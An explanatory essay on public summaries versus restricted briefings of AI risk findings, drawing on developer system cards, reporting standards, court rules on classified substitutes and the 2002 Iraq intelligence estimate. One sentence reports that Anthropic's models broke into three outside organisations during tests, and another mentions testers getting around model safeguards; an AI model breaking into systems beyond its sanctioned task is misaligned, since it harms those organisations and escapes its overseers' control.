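# Public summaries and restricted briefings on AI risks

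## What a two-tier disclosure is and why it is used

Two-tier disclosure means giving selected readers a full account of a risk and the public a shortened one. US intelligence agencies do this with classified estimates. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, now do it with their assessments of the models' dangers.

A recent release shows how the two accounts relate. On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on its tests of a model, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.1. The executive summary has two sentences on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. About fifteen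 pages of test results follow later in the card. For its wider argument about risk, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report of August 2026 and links to a version that it redacted before publication.

The full version is the complete text, with its methods, numbers, caveats and any hazardous detail. The public summary is the text that anyone may read, whether its author wrote it afresh or cut passages from the full version. The restricted tier is the group of people and bodies who may see the full version. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was in that tier for an earlier Risk Report, from February 2026. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers say they had a text with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

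Companies choose their restricted readers by invitation and agreement, while governments choose theirs by law. A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information. The person must normally also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. An official with a clearance for nuclear matters, for example, has no right to browse files on biological weapons. Classification also affects AI companies. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, drew up a list of nuclear risks for use in protecting AI models, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. The team then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic has publicly reported that the classifier distinguished concerning nuclear conversations from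 harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, but the NNSA decides who can see the list.

### What a capability evaluation contains

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, in this context something dangerous. A full write-up gives the task, the method, the score, a statement of uncertainty and a judgment. Anyone who shortens it has to choose which of these to drop. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, is detailed enough to show all five.

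Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In one of Anthropic's tests, called DNA synthesis screening evasion, the model must design fragments that would pass this screening and then assemble into a virus that causes disease. The test covers ten pathogens and more than one screening method. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 5, including one without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score. It had set two levels of concern. A model reaches the low level if it evades at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and the high level if it evades every method for at least one pathogen. Opus 5 evaded at least one method for seven of the ten. This result is quite uncertain, because parts of the grading vary from model to model and Anthropic is not confident that a difference in scores means a difference in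 real attempts at evasion. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 falls short of the low level.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, despite the model's high scores on several tests. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.221, and beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants in a test of RNA design and prediction. Anthropic regards the RNA test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", and had other evidence that Claude Mythos 5, which it had also placed below the threshold, was the stronger model. It ran no trials with human participants on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not advance the frontier. Someone told only that Opus 5 stayed below the threshold would not know about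 the high scores or the missing trials, which both affect how much confidence to place in the conclusion.

A conclusion can also be right but poorly supported, and a summary that gives only the conclusion can't show this. METR (2026) raised this objection to part of the February Risk Report. Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, but they based this partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release and found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish the point.

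### Secrecy, delay and restricted models

With a two-tier disclosure, the public at least learns that a finding exists and can ask for more detail, which it could not do under total secrecy.

Delayed publication also differs from two-tier disclosure, because everyone eventually reads the same text. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program may tell its maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details. In a two-tier disclosure, the restricted version may never become public. Some bodies publish a summary after a delay. The British government's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends it had observed.

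Restricting a model is also separate from restricting findings about it. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone may use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted. The test results for Mythos 5.1 are in the public system card, so people who may not use the model can still read about it. Conversely, a developer can put a model on general sale but withhold part of its risk assessment.

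### Why developers and governments withhold detail

The most serious reason for restricting details is the risk of misuse. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In the DNA screening test, the finding that Opus 5 got past some screening for seven pathogens is of little use to an attacker, but the sequences themselves, each listed with the name of the screening method it defeated, would be close to a set of instructions. A restricted tier reduces this hazard but does not remove it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that malicious actors could intercept a confidential report and that its intended recipients could misuse it. They put the capacity to protect sensitive information first in their list of qualities a government recipient should have.

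Other details would help an intruder attack the developer itself. An appendix on cybersecurity by Kolt and colleagues gives examples, including known flaws in the software a company uses to build its models and the locations of the data centres where it trains them. Kolt and colleagues would share both only with government. An author can often still describe protections in general terms. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a public section on notable security controls, and the entry just before it in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

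Companies have much more reason to keep trade secrets from rivals than from a regulator. Kolt and colleagues base their scheme, which they call differential disclosure, on this difference. Other developers and independent experts would receive reports on safety incidents, which would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Only government would receive information about how companies build their models. The general public would not receive any category of information. Kolt and colleagues concede that safety information is hard to separate from trade secrets. A technique for making a model behave well, for example, is a safety measure that others could learn from, but it is also part of what the company sells.

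Sometimes the law requires a developer to keep information from the public. Anthropic could not publish a classified list on its own authority. Executive Order 14409 governs US testing of the most capable models, and a company that learned the classified threshold of cyber capability under that order would have to keep it secret. Incident logs may contain users' personal data, which privacy law protects.

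Companies rarely give embarrassment as a reason for a redaction, but people who design disclosure schemes take it seriously. Kolt and colleagues count damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits among the main obstacles to candid reporting. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. They suggest removing the developer's name from some reports before other companies and outside experts read them, while government would still know it. They also suggest a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability for what it reports under the scheme. Neither measure helps a reader of the published text tell why a passage was withheld, because a company can have both security and reputational reasons to withhold it. For example, an account of how a company's monitoring failed could help an intruder and embarrass the company.

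### The case for two tiers

Suppose a developer finds a model that reliably defeats DNA screening. The firms that make DNA could repair their screens, and officials could press them to do it quickly, but both would need the sequences and methods. Almost nobody else could use those details to protect anyone, and a few people could use them to do great harm. If the developer sends the details to the firms and officials and tells everyone else only that the problem exists, society gets most of the protection with a small part of the danger. Citizens still know enough to ask their representatives what is being done about it. A government can also release a withheld passage later, but it cannot take a passage back once it is published.

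The nuclear classifier is evidence that two-tier disclosure can work in practice. Anthropic says nuclear risks are challenging for a private company to evaluate alone because the relevant information is so sensitive. If the NNSA could have shared only what it could also publish, Anthropic would have had much less information for building the classifier.

A ban on restricted versions would also probably not bring full openness. A developer that had to publish everything it wrote down could write down less or, as Kolt and colleagues fear, look less hard for risks.

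This arrangement assumes that officials can act on what they read. Kolt and colleagues ask that a government recipient have good security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond. In 2024 they wrote that governments still had to develop this combination. The restricted tier also lacks some benefits of publication. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results gives the public evidence on which to base its trust and lets third parties scrutinise the methods, which helps a young field improve. Several developers already share many details with national AI safety institutes. An institute can scrutinise a method well, but other researchers learn little if it must keep the details confidential.

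### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

Specialists who estimate AI risk have backed tiered disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. In the paper, a risk model traces the path from a hazard to a harm and attaches numbers to it. For a cyberattack, the numbers might be how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage follows.

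Participants supported widely sharing the higher-level insights from such risk models, while reserving detailed scenarios, parameters and some structural components for trusted technical bodies. Their main reason was that, as with the disclosure of software flaws, publication improves preparedness and accountability but too much detail invites misuse. For example, a risk model can identify the step at which most attacks fail, which would be useful to an attacker. Participants also suggested that the structure of a model is often more useful to others than its raw parameter values, which are more sensitive and transfer less well from one setting to another. Some also argued that, apart from concerns about misuse, having several levels of detail lets each recipient get what fits its clearance or legal mandate.

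Participants also discussed liability. A developer, evaluator or government body that reveals a risk before a remedy exists may face legal or reputational consequences, and Jackson and colleagues warn that without protection it may have strong reasons to suppress what it knows. Participants proposed safe harbours and a trusted body outside government and industry to handle shared information. This body would be modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators.

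Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered transparency rather than all-or-nothing disclosure". However, they do not say how many of the 22 experts in risk modelling agreed, and they list the design of tiered regimes among the topics that still need research. These experts are the sort of people a restricted tier would admit, so their support is weak evidence of how the arrangement looks to people it would exclude.

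### Three questions about any two-tier disclosure

A faithful summary leaves its reader with about the same view of a risk's size and certainty as the full version would. The developer usually writes the summary, and Jackson and colleagues note that frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risks of their systems.

Holding elected office does not guarantee access to the full text. After Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent the company a follow-up letter about what it had disclosed to government bodies, affected parties and the public. The letter also listed further questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

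Readers who see only the public version have to make assumptions about what was left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the public version of the August 2026 report at length and praised Anthropic for revealing much that it did not have to. On balance, the report moderately improved his view of the situation, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

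## How a full finding is cut down to a public summary

An author who shortens a risk finding can delete the method, replace numbers with ranges, name a category of risk instead of a route to harm, merge several findings, or drop the caveats and the dissent. Only some of these cuts make the summary meaningfully safer to publish, but each one keeps readers from judging some part of the finding. An author can use any of them to hide an unwelcome result, which is called strategic withholding, but the cuts can also mislead readers when the author is honest.

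*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for AI developers, is one guide to what readers lose in a public summary. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, refined with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover only reporting, so a developer could meet all 28 with a badly flawed test, as long as outsiders had enough information to find the flaws.

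### Method and numbers

Some details of how a model was tested are dangerous to publish. Testers often try to get around a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a list of the methods that worked would help people who want to misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such methods out of a public report if they share them with at least one outside body, such as a government AI safety institute.

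Most of the method is harmless to publish, however. An attacker gains very little from knowing the number of questions, the number of runs, the version of the model or the qualifications of the graders. Without these details, a reader can't interpret a low score. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it badly, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. Only a lack of knowledge is very reassuring, because someone may later find a better prompt or a way past the safeguards.

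Replacing a score with a band, or with the words "below threshold", gives a little protection, since an attacker might learn from an exact score that a model is worth trying. But readers can no longer tell how close the model came to the threshold, or whether new models are getting closer to it. For example, Claude Opus 5 evaded some DNA screening for seven pathogens out of ten and fell below Anthropic's low level of concern, but a model that evaded none would have fallen below it too.

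Readers also need to know what a score above or below the threshold is evidence of, and how strong that evidence is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for an imaginary test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. In the sample, the developer treats a score under 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher score as only minor evidence that the model has such skill. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish these ranges and state whether they chose them before running the test, because a developer could otherwise change the threshold after seeing the score.

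In another piece of their sample text, a model scores 47.3% on average and 68.8% in its best run. If the same 60% threshold applied here, the developer could truthfully report an average below it even though the best run was well above it. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most informative figures, since a single dangerous answer can have serious consequences.

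### Pathways and merged findings

Replacing a specific pathway with a broad category, such as "biological risk", removes the most danger. A full description might include the pathogen, the steps for making it and the obstacle the model helped someone overcome. The category omits these details, but readers then can't tell whether the developer is worried about a student or a state laboratory, whether the test resembled anything such people would do, or which defences would help.

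Many levels of detail are possible between these extremes. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and by what means. Their example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate training in science, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. Readers learn a good deal from this description, which contains no instructions. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to publish a test question safely. They black out the pathogen's name and about 1,000 words of the answer in their sample, but leave the question's structure and a note that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test.

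Merging findings can also protect the public, because separate results may reveal the subjects in which a model is most useful to an attacker. But a merged result can hide differences between its parts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI chatbots. The main result combined three tasks, and 5.2% of the chatbot group completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In the cell culture task alone, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The combined result hides this difference because nearly everyone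 failed at least one of the three tasks, so improvement in the others could hardly change the figure.

Developers usually go further and merge the results of many tests into one verdict. McCaslin and colleagues ask them to explain how much each test contributed. In the sample text, the imaginary developer calls a trial with novices its primary evidence and a test of academic knowledge minor evidence. It also lists as important its assessments of twelve threat scenarios that are too hazardous to report in detail. Readers would at least know that the verdict depends partly on evidence the public can't check, and that six US government biosecurity experts had confirmed the verdict based on the test results and this internal evidence.

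### Caveats and dissent

Cutting a caveat from a public summary rarely protects anyone. The main exception is a caveat that reveals an untested weakness, such as a statement that the developer never checked whether its filters work in a certain language. Most caveats concern a small sample, an older version of the model, or a task that only partly resembles the real one. When an author cuts these, readers mistake a tentative judgment for a firm one, as many did with the US government's 2002 white paper on Iraqi weapons.

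*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets rules for how US intelligence agencies keep uncertainty in a shortened text. A tearline is a portion of an intelligence report that gives the substance of a more secret one without its sources and methods, so that the agency can send it to more people, including local police. Its facts and judgments must be consistent with the original report. If an agency passes on an unevaluated threat against a specific target in the United States, it must label the source's credibility, for example as "undetermined" or "potentially credible", and add as much context as it can without exposing the source. If its view of the source changes, it must tell the recipients. It must also justify any refusal to supply a tearline.

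These rules are good evidence that an author can remove a secret source and still tell readers how far to trust it, though they don't show that agencies always do. The duty to attach tearlines does not extend to National Intelligence Estimates.

Removing the names of staff who disagreed with a finding can protect them from pressure, but removing the disagreement itself seldom makes anyone safer. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether notable disagreements arose, even if there were none. In their sample text, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to a rating of medium risk. An outside panel backs the rating by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep it but add monitoring and bring forward the next evaluation. A summary that said only "medium risk" would be accurate, but its readers would probably be more confident in the rating than the team was.

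### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, a developer randomly assigns 40 novices to two groups of 20. Both groups attempt the same hazardous task, one with the developer's model and one without it. Six people succeed with the model (30%) and two succeed without it (10%).

The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is

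√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.122, or about 12 percentage points.

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −4 to 44 percentage points. This is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The approximation is crude with so few successes, but the evidence is also weak under an exact calculation. If the model made no difference and the same eight people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would divide them at least this unevenly about 24% of the time.

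The developer could now truthfully write that success tripled, from 10% to 30%, or that the trial found no statistically significant effect, because the interval includes zero. Readers of the first statement will probably think the model is dangerous, and readers of the second will probably think it is safe. Neither group learns that the trial was too small to distinguish a model that has no effect from one that raises success by 44 percentage points.

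Publishing the interval would not help an attacker, because it reveals nothing about the task, the materials or the model's answers. The success rates might persuade someone that the model is worth trying, but "success tripled" would be more persuasive, and the interval only makes the result look less certain.

Hong and colleagues' trial could give readers the same two impressions. For the three combined tasks, the chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. One author could summarise this trial as "no significant difference" and another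 as "a 40% increase". Hong and colleagues published both results with their intervals. The chatbots date from mid-2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

A dispute about an earlier model, GPT-4, shows why readers also need to know the method. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported that GPT-4's effects on participants' scores were not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI concluded GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that critics objected to a statistical correction that had changed which results counted as significant. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the correction needless and argued that groups of 25 were far too small to show that GPT-4 had no effect. The critics could make these arguments because they knew the group sizes and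 the correction, which a summary giving only the conclusion would have left out.

### The American standard for a substitute

Courts have long had to decide when a shortened text is good enough, because defendants sometimes need classified information for their defence. In US federal prosecutions, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs this decision. Once a court has authorised the disclosure of specific classified information, section 6(c) of the Act, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), lets the government offer instead either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

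The judge holds a hearing on the substitute, in private if the Attorney General asks, and compares how well the substitute and the secret original would serve the defense. Suppose an official accused of lying about a conversation says he forgot it because he was dealing with a terrorist threat. A statement admitting that he spent the morning on an urgent and credible threat to a large city might serve him as well as the secret briefing, without exposing an informant. A statement that he "worked on security matters" would be too vague to help him, because a jury could not tell from it how distracted he was likely to be.

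In *U.S. v. Libby*, the prosecution of a former chief of staff to the US vice president, the court interpreted this test using a Senate report on the Act, in which senators presumed that a defendant should not be worse off because the information in his case is classified. Congress later used the same test for military commissions, in chapter 47A of title 10 of the US Code, where it covers redactions as well as summaries.

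### The gist in British control order cases

The British standard comes from a dispute over control orders, which the Home Secretary could impose on people suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders were close to house arrest. A court reviewing an order could rely on closed material, evidence that neither the suspect nor his own lawyers could see. A special advocate read this material and argued on the suspect's behalf, but after reading it needed the court's permission to speak to him. The advocate could look for contradictions and innocent explanations in the evidence, but could not offer an alibi that only the suspect knew about.

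In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled how much a suspect must be told, following a ruling that the European Court of Human Rights had made earlier that year. He must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The European court gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can answer that he was elsewhere, even if he never learns who reported him. If the allegations he sees are purely general and the closed material is decisive, the hearing is unfair, however strong that material is.

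Judges call this minimum the gist. A trial judge reads the closed material and decides in each case how specific the gist has to be. Lord Hope warned that "detail must be met with detail", so if the case against someone depends on particular meetings, that person needs to know which ones. A minister who won't disclose enough can't rely on the material, and the court must quash the order if it depends on that material. In an earlier case, Baroness Hale remarked that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they first thought.

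Lord Hoffmann accepted the result with "very considerable regret", because he believed the European court was wrong. He thought that evidence an experienced tribunal finds irrefutable usually is irrefutable, and that a rigid minimum might destroy the control order system. Lord Phillips accepted that the old approach would have carried no significant risk of unjust results, but he gave several reasons for a fixed rule. A judge often can't be confident that a suspect has no answer to evidence he hasn't seen. The suspect's family and friends will also resent a sanction that nobody explains, and the wider public needs to see justice done instead of taking it on trust.

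Arguments about detail continued under the rule. Later in 2009, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*, counsel told Mr Justice Collins that his client still could not give meaningful instructions on the allegations he had seen.

The American test compares the substitute with the original. The British test sets a minimum level of disclosure, so a gist can be adequate even if the suspect would have been much better off with the full evidence.

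### Why the public is harder to write for

Judges can apply these standards because the reader needs the summary only to answer a case, whereas public readers have more varied needs. A voter may want to know whether to support a new law, a hospital whether to prepare for an outbreak, and a DNA company whether its screening works, so a summary that is adequate for the voter may be useless to the company.

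A suspect also knows where he was on a given date, so a short, specific allegation can be enough for him to show that the government is wrong. Most citizens know only what the developer publishes about a model's laboratory skills, so they can't correct a misleading summary from memory. The developer has to assume that attackers will read whatever it publishes. There is usually no judge to read both the full finding and the summary before the summary comes out.

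### A working test of a faithful summary

Readers use a risk summary for different purposes, but nearly all of them first form a view of how large the risk is and how certain the finding is. This view can replace the defence in the American test. To test a summary, someone could recruit two similar groups of readers who have no stake in the result and have permission to see the full version. One group reads the full version and the other reads only the summary. Both then estimate how likely the harm is, give a range around the estimate and rate the strength of the evidence. If the groups' answers differ much, the summary is not faithful.

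Few developers are likely to run such an experiment for every finding. A quicker check is based on the British objection to general assertions. A reviewer who has read the full version asks whether each sentence of the summary would still be true if the finding were much more alarming, much less alarming or much less certain. "Success tripled" would also be true of a trial with 400 people and the same success rates, where the interval would run from about 12 to 28 points. "No statistically significant effect" would also be true if two people in each group had succeeded. When a sentence fails the check, the author adds the detail that separates the cases, unless there is a specific way that detail would help someone do harm.

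For the invented trial, the developer could write: "Six of 20 novices completed a hazardous laboratory task with the model, and two of 20 without it. The difference was 20 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 44), so the trial was too small to show whether the model helps." This summary reveals no details of the task and should leave readers about as worried and unsure as if they had read the full results.

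The reader still can't judge whether the task was a realistic step towards a weapon, because that depends on details the developer has good reason to withhold. McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation, in which an independent body reads what the developer left out and makes a public statement about it in the developer's report. The attestation's value depends on how competent and independent that body is. It also needs to cover the quality of the test as well as the accuracy of the summary, because an accurate summary of a poor test would give readers the same mistaken view as the full version.

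## Classified intelligence estimates and their public key judgments

National Intelligence Estimates are the most formal joint judgments of US intelligence agencies. Each estimate addresses a national security question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons, and the full version is secret. It opens with its main conclusions, called the key judgments, and the government occasionally publishes these or a rewritten version of them. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the government published a rewritten version of the key judgments on Iraq's weapons. It released the original, secret key judgments the next year, so anyone can compare the two.

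### How agencies agree on an estimate

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, produces the estimates. Treverton (2013) describes the steps in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA. A senior official, Congress or the council itself proposes a subject. One or two of the council's officers set out the questions, and an analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes a draft. Each participating agency reviews the draft separately, and then their representatives go through it together line by line. For the 2007 estimate on Iran, this took several rounds of several days each. The heads of the agencies then approve the text. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the process normally takes from several months to more than a year.

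The finished estimate goes to the president, senior officials and the two congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that the law requires the council to include individual agencies' alternative views whenever it considers this appropriate. An agency that disagrees can therefore state its view in the main text or in a footnote, where readers can see which agency it is.

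These dissents matter partly because the agreed text is a compromise. John McLaughlin, a deputy director of central intelligence who had run the estimates, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down judgments. Other officials told the staff that it was valuable because it reveals disagreements. If both are right, a summary that keeps only the agreed text omits the disagreements, which are the most useful product of the process.

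Key judgments from classified intelligence estimates are rarely published. Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008) reported that Mike McConnell, who became director of national intelligence in 2007, counted only a handful of published key judgments among hundreds of estimates. Congress demanded some of these releases, one followed a leak, and the president ordered another against the wishes of his intelligence officials.

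### The Iraq white paper and estimate of 2002

In the Iraq case, work on the public document began before work on the classified estimate. In May 2002 the National Security Council, which advises the president, asked intelligence officials for a public, unclassified white paper on Iraq's banned weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee established this in a 2004 inquiry, which the Los Angeles Times summarised in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. A draft existed by July, before Congress had asked for an estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compared the draft with the final paper and found the same illustrations and much of the same argument.

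Members of the Senate committee asked for an intelligence estimate on Iraq in September, as President George W. Bush's administration was making its public case for war. One of them recalls in the Belfer Center's *Rushing Past Warning Signs* that they were stunned to learn that none existed. They also wanted estimates on the likely course of an invasion and on plans for the occupation, but George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, insisted on limiting the work to Iraq's weapons. Analysts finished in about four weeks, and Congress received the estimate on 1 October. It was 93 pages long, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006).

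Officials at the National Intelligence Council made a public version by merging the existing white paper with declassified parts of the estimate. The CIA released it on 4 October. Readers took it for a summary of the estimate, although much of the text predated the estimate. Few members of Congress had read the full classified text when Congress voted to authorise the use of force about a week later.

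The public could first check the white paper against the estimate in July 2003, after the invasion, when the White House released excerpts that included the classified key judgments. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints these judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) and the Los Angeles Times compare passages from them with the white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The table shows five of the differences.

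| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard, sarin" and the same two |
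| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones | "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", but the Air Force's intelligence director "does not agree" | "most analysts believe probably is intended to deliver biological warfare agents" |
| Means of biological attack | "bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers, and covert operatives" | The same, plus "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

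### What the changes did to the meaning

The Carnegie Endowment counted five findings from which the public version dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess". Analysts use these phrases for conclusions they have inferred from incomplete evidence, and without them the findings read like observed facts. The public version added "probably" to the passage on chemical weapons, but the word applies only to which agents Iraq was making, and not to the claim that it was making any, which was also an inference.

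However, the loss of these phrases probably mattered less than critics suggested. The classified key judgments end with a list of confidence levels, so someone who read "we judge" in the full version would also have read that the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

Other cuts removed more serious doubts. In the classified version, analysts judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts and admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects". The white paper's key judgments stated instead that "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts". A sentence in the body mentioned the missing information but described it as "yet to be uncovered" because of Iraqi concealment. The classified version also blamed Iraqi deception, but it told readers plainly that the agencies knew little. Readers of the public version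 would be more likely to take the lack of evidence as a sign of guilt.

The white paper also replaced disagreements between agencies with the phrase "most analysts". Readers could take this to mean that a few individuals had doubts, and could not tell that whole agencies had rejected a judgment in their own field. The agency that dissented on drones had primary responsibility for analysing the technology, as the Senate committee pointed out. It thought the small size of Iraq's new drone suggested a reconnaissance role. Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech that October. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and also doubted that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

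The added phrase about the US homeland is also misleading because it leaves out what might provoke an attack. In the classified key judgments, the agencies wrote that Iraq appeared for now to be holding back from terrorist attacks in the United States, but would probably attempt clandestine ones if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. They had low confidence in their assessment of whether it would. The Carnegie Endowment found that the public version omitted these judgments and their confidence levels. Someone deciding whether to support an invasion would therefore learn that Iraq might be able to attack the United States, but not that an invasion was one of the things most likely to provoke it.

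Nearly all the changes that affected how sure or how united the agencies seemed made the case against Iraq look stronger. But Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, overstated this when he said the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous picture. The Carnegie Endowment also listed cuts that made the public version less alarming, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, and a remark that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Some changes were routine and protected detail with little loss of information. For example, the estimate gave 2007 to 2009 as the likely date for an Iraqi bomb made without foreign material, and the white paper gave "the last half of the decade".

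### Why the two versions differed

The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Its staff asked intelligence officials why "we judge" and "we assess" had disappeared. The officials said they had expected the white paper to represent the whole US government, so they removed the "we", which had meant the intelligence agencies, "purely for stylistic reasons".

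This explanation is plausible in part, and it might explain the missing clause that begins "although we have little specific information". But an editor who wanted to avoid "we" could have written "US intelligence agencies judge". Style also doesn't explain the lost Air Force footnote or the added words about the homeland. The committee asked who had inserted those words. According to a committee aide, Tenet and Stu Cohen, who had overseen the estimate as the council's acting chairman, "did not know and could not explain". After a year of investigation, the staff were still trying to find out how the main differences had arisen.

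The CIA had given a security reason for some of the omissions. On 7 October 2002, three days after the white paper, it answered a request from Senator Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, to declassify more. Tenet wrote in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the agency did not want to give Saddam Hussein a blueprint of its "capabilities and shortcomings", or show him how it expected him to act. A government preparing for a possible war has good reason to hide the gaps in what it knows about its enemy. Yet the letter also declassified some of the withheld judgments about when Saddam might use his weapons. If the CIA could safely release them then, it could probably have included them in the white paper.

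Prados is a historian at the National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents. He believes that political pressure shaped the paper. He found that every change between the July draft and the final text strengthened the charges against Iraq, and that the changes closely matched comments from a Pentagon policy office. Official inquiries by the Senate committee and a presidential commission had found no politicisation, but Prados replies that both reported incidents that suggest the opposite. He also cites Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, who said that politicisation is usually subtle and analysts are reluctant to admit it. James Clapper, who took part in the 2002 estimate and later became director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the errors came from "ineptitude", not political pressure.

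The evidence does not settle whether anyone meant to mislead. Officials who had to merge two documents in a few days could have lost caveats by accident. But haste is a poor explanation for an added threat, and the Pentagon comments give Prados's account some support.

Even a faithful summary would have repeated the main error, because the estimate itself was wrong. After the invasion, investigators found no active programme to make weapons of mass destruction. The Senate committee found that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. David Kay, who led the search for the weapons and had read the classified estimate, told PBS that the difference between the two versions was "practically trivial" and that neither had any substance. Both versions did carry the same central message, but the classified one also included objections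 from agencies whose doubts proved justified, and an admission that might have led a sceptical reader to ask for the evidence.

### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on Iraqi weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, prepared the dossier, drawing on its own work. In *Shaping the Debate*, Prados and Ames argue that Prime Minister Tony Blair's advisers and communications staff heavily influenced the text.

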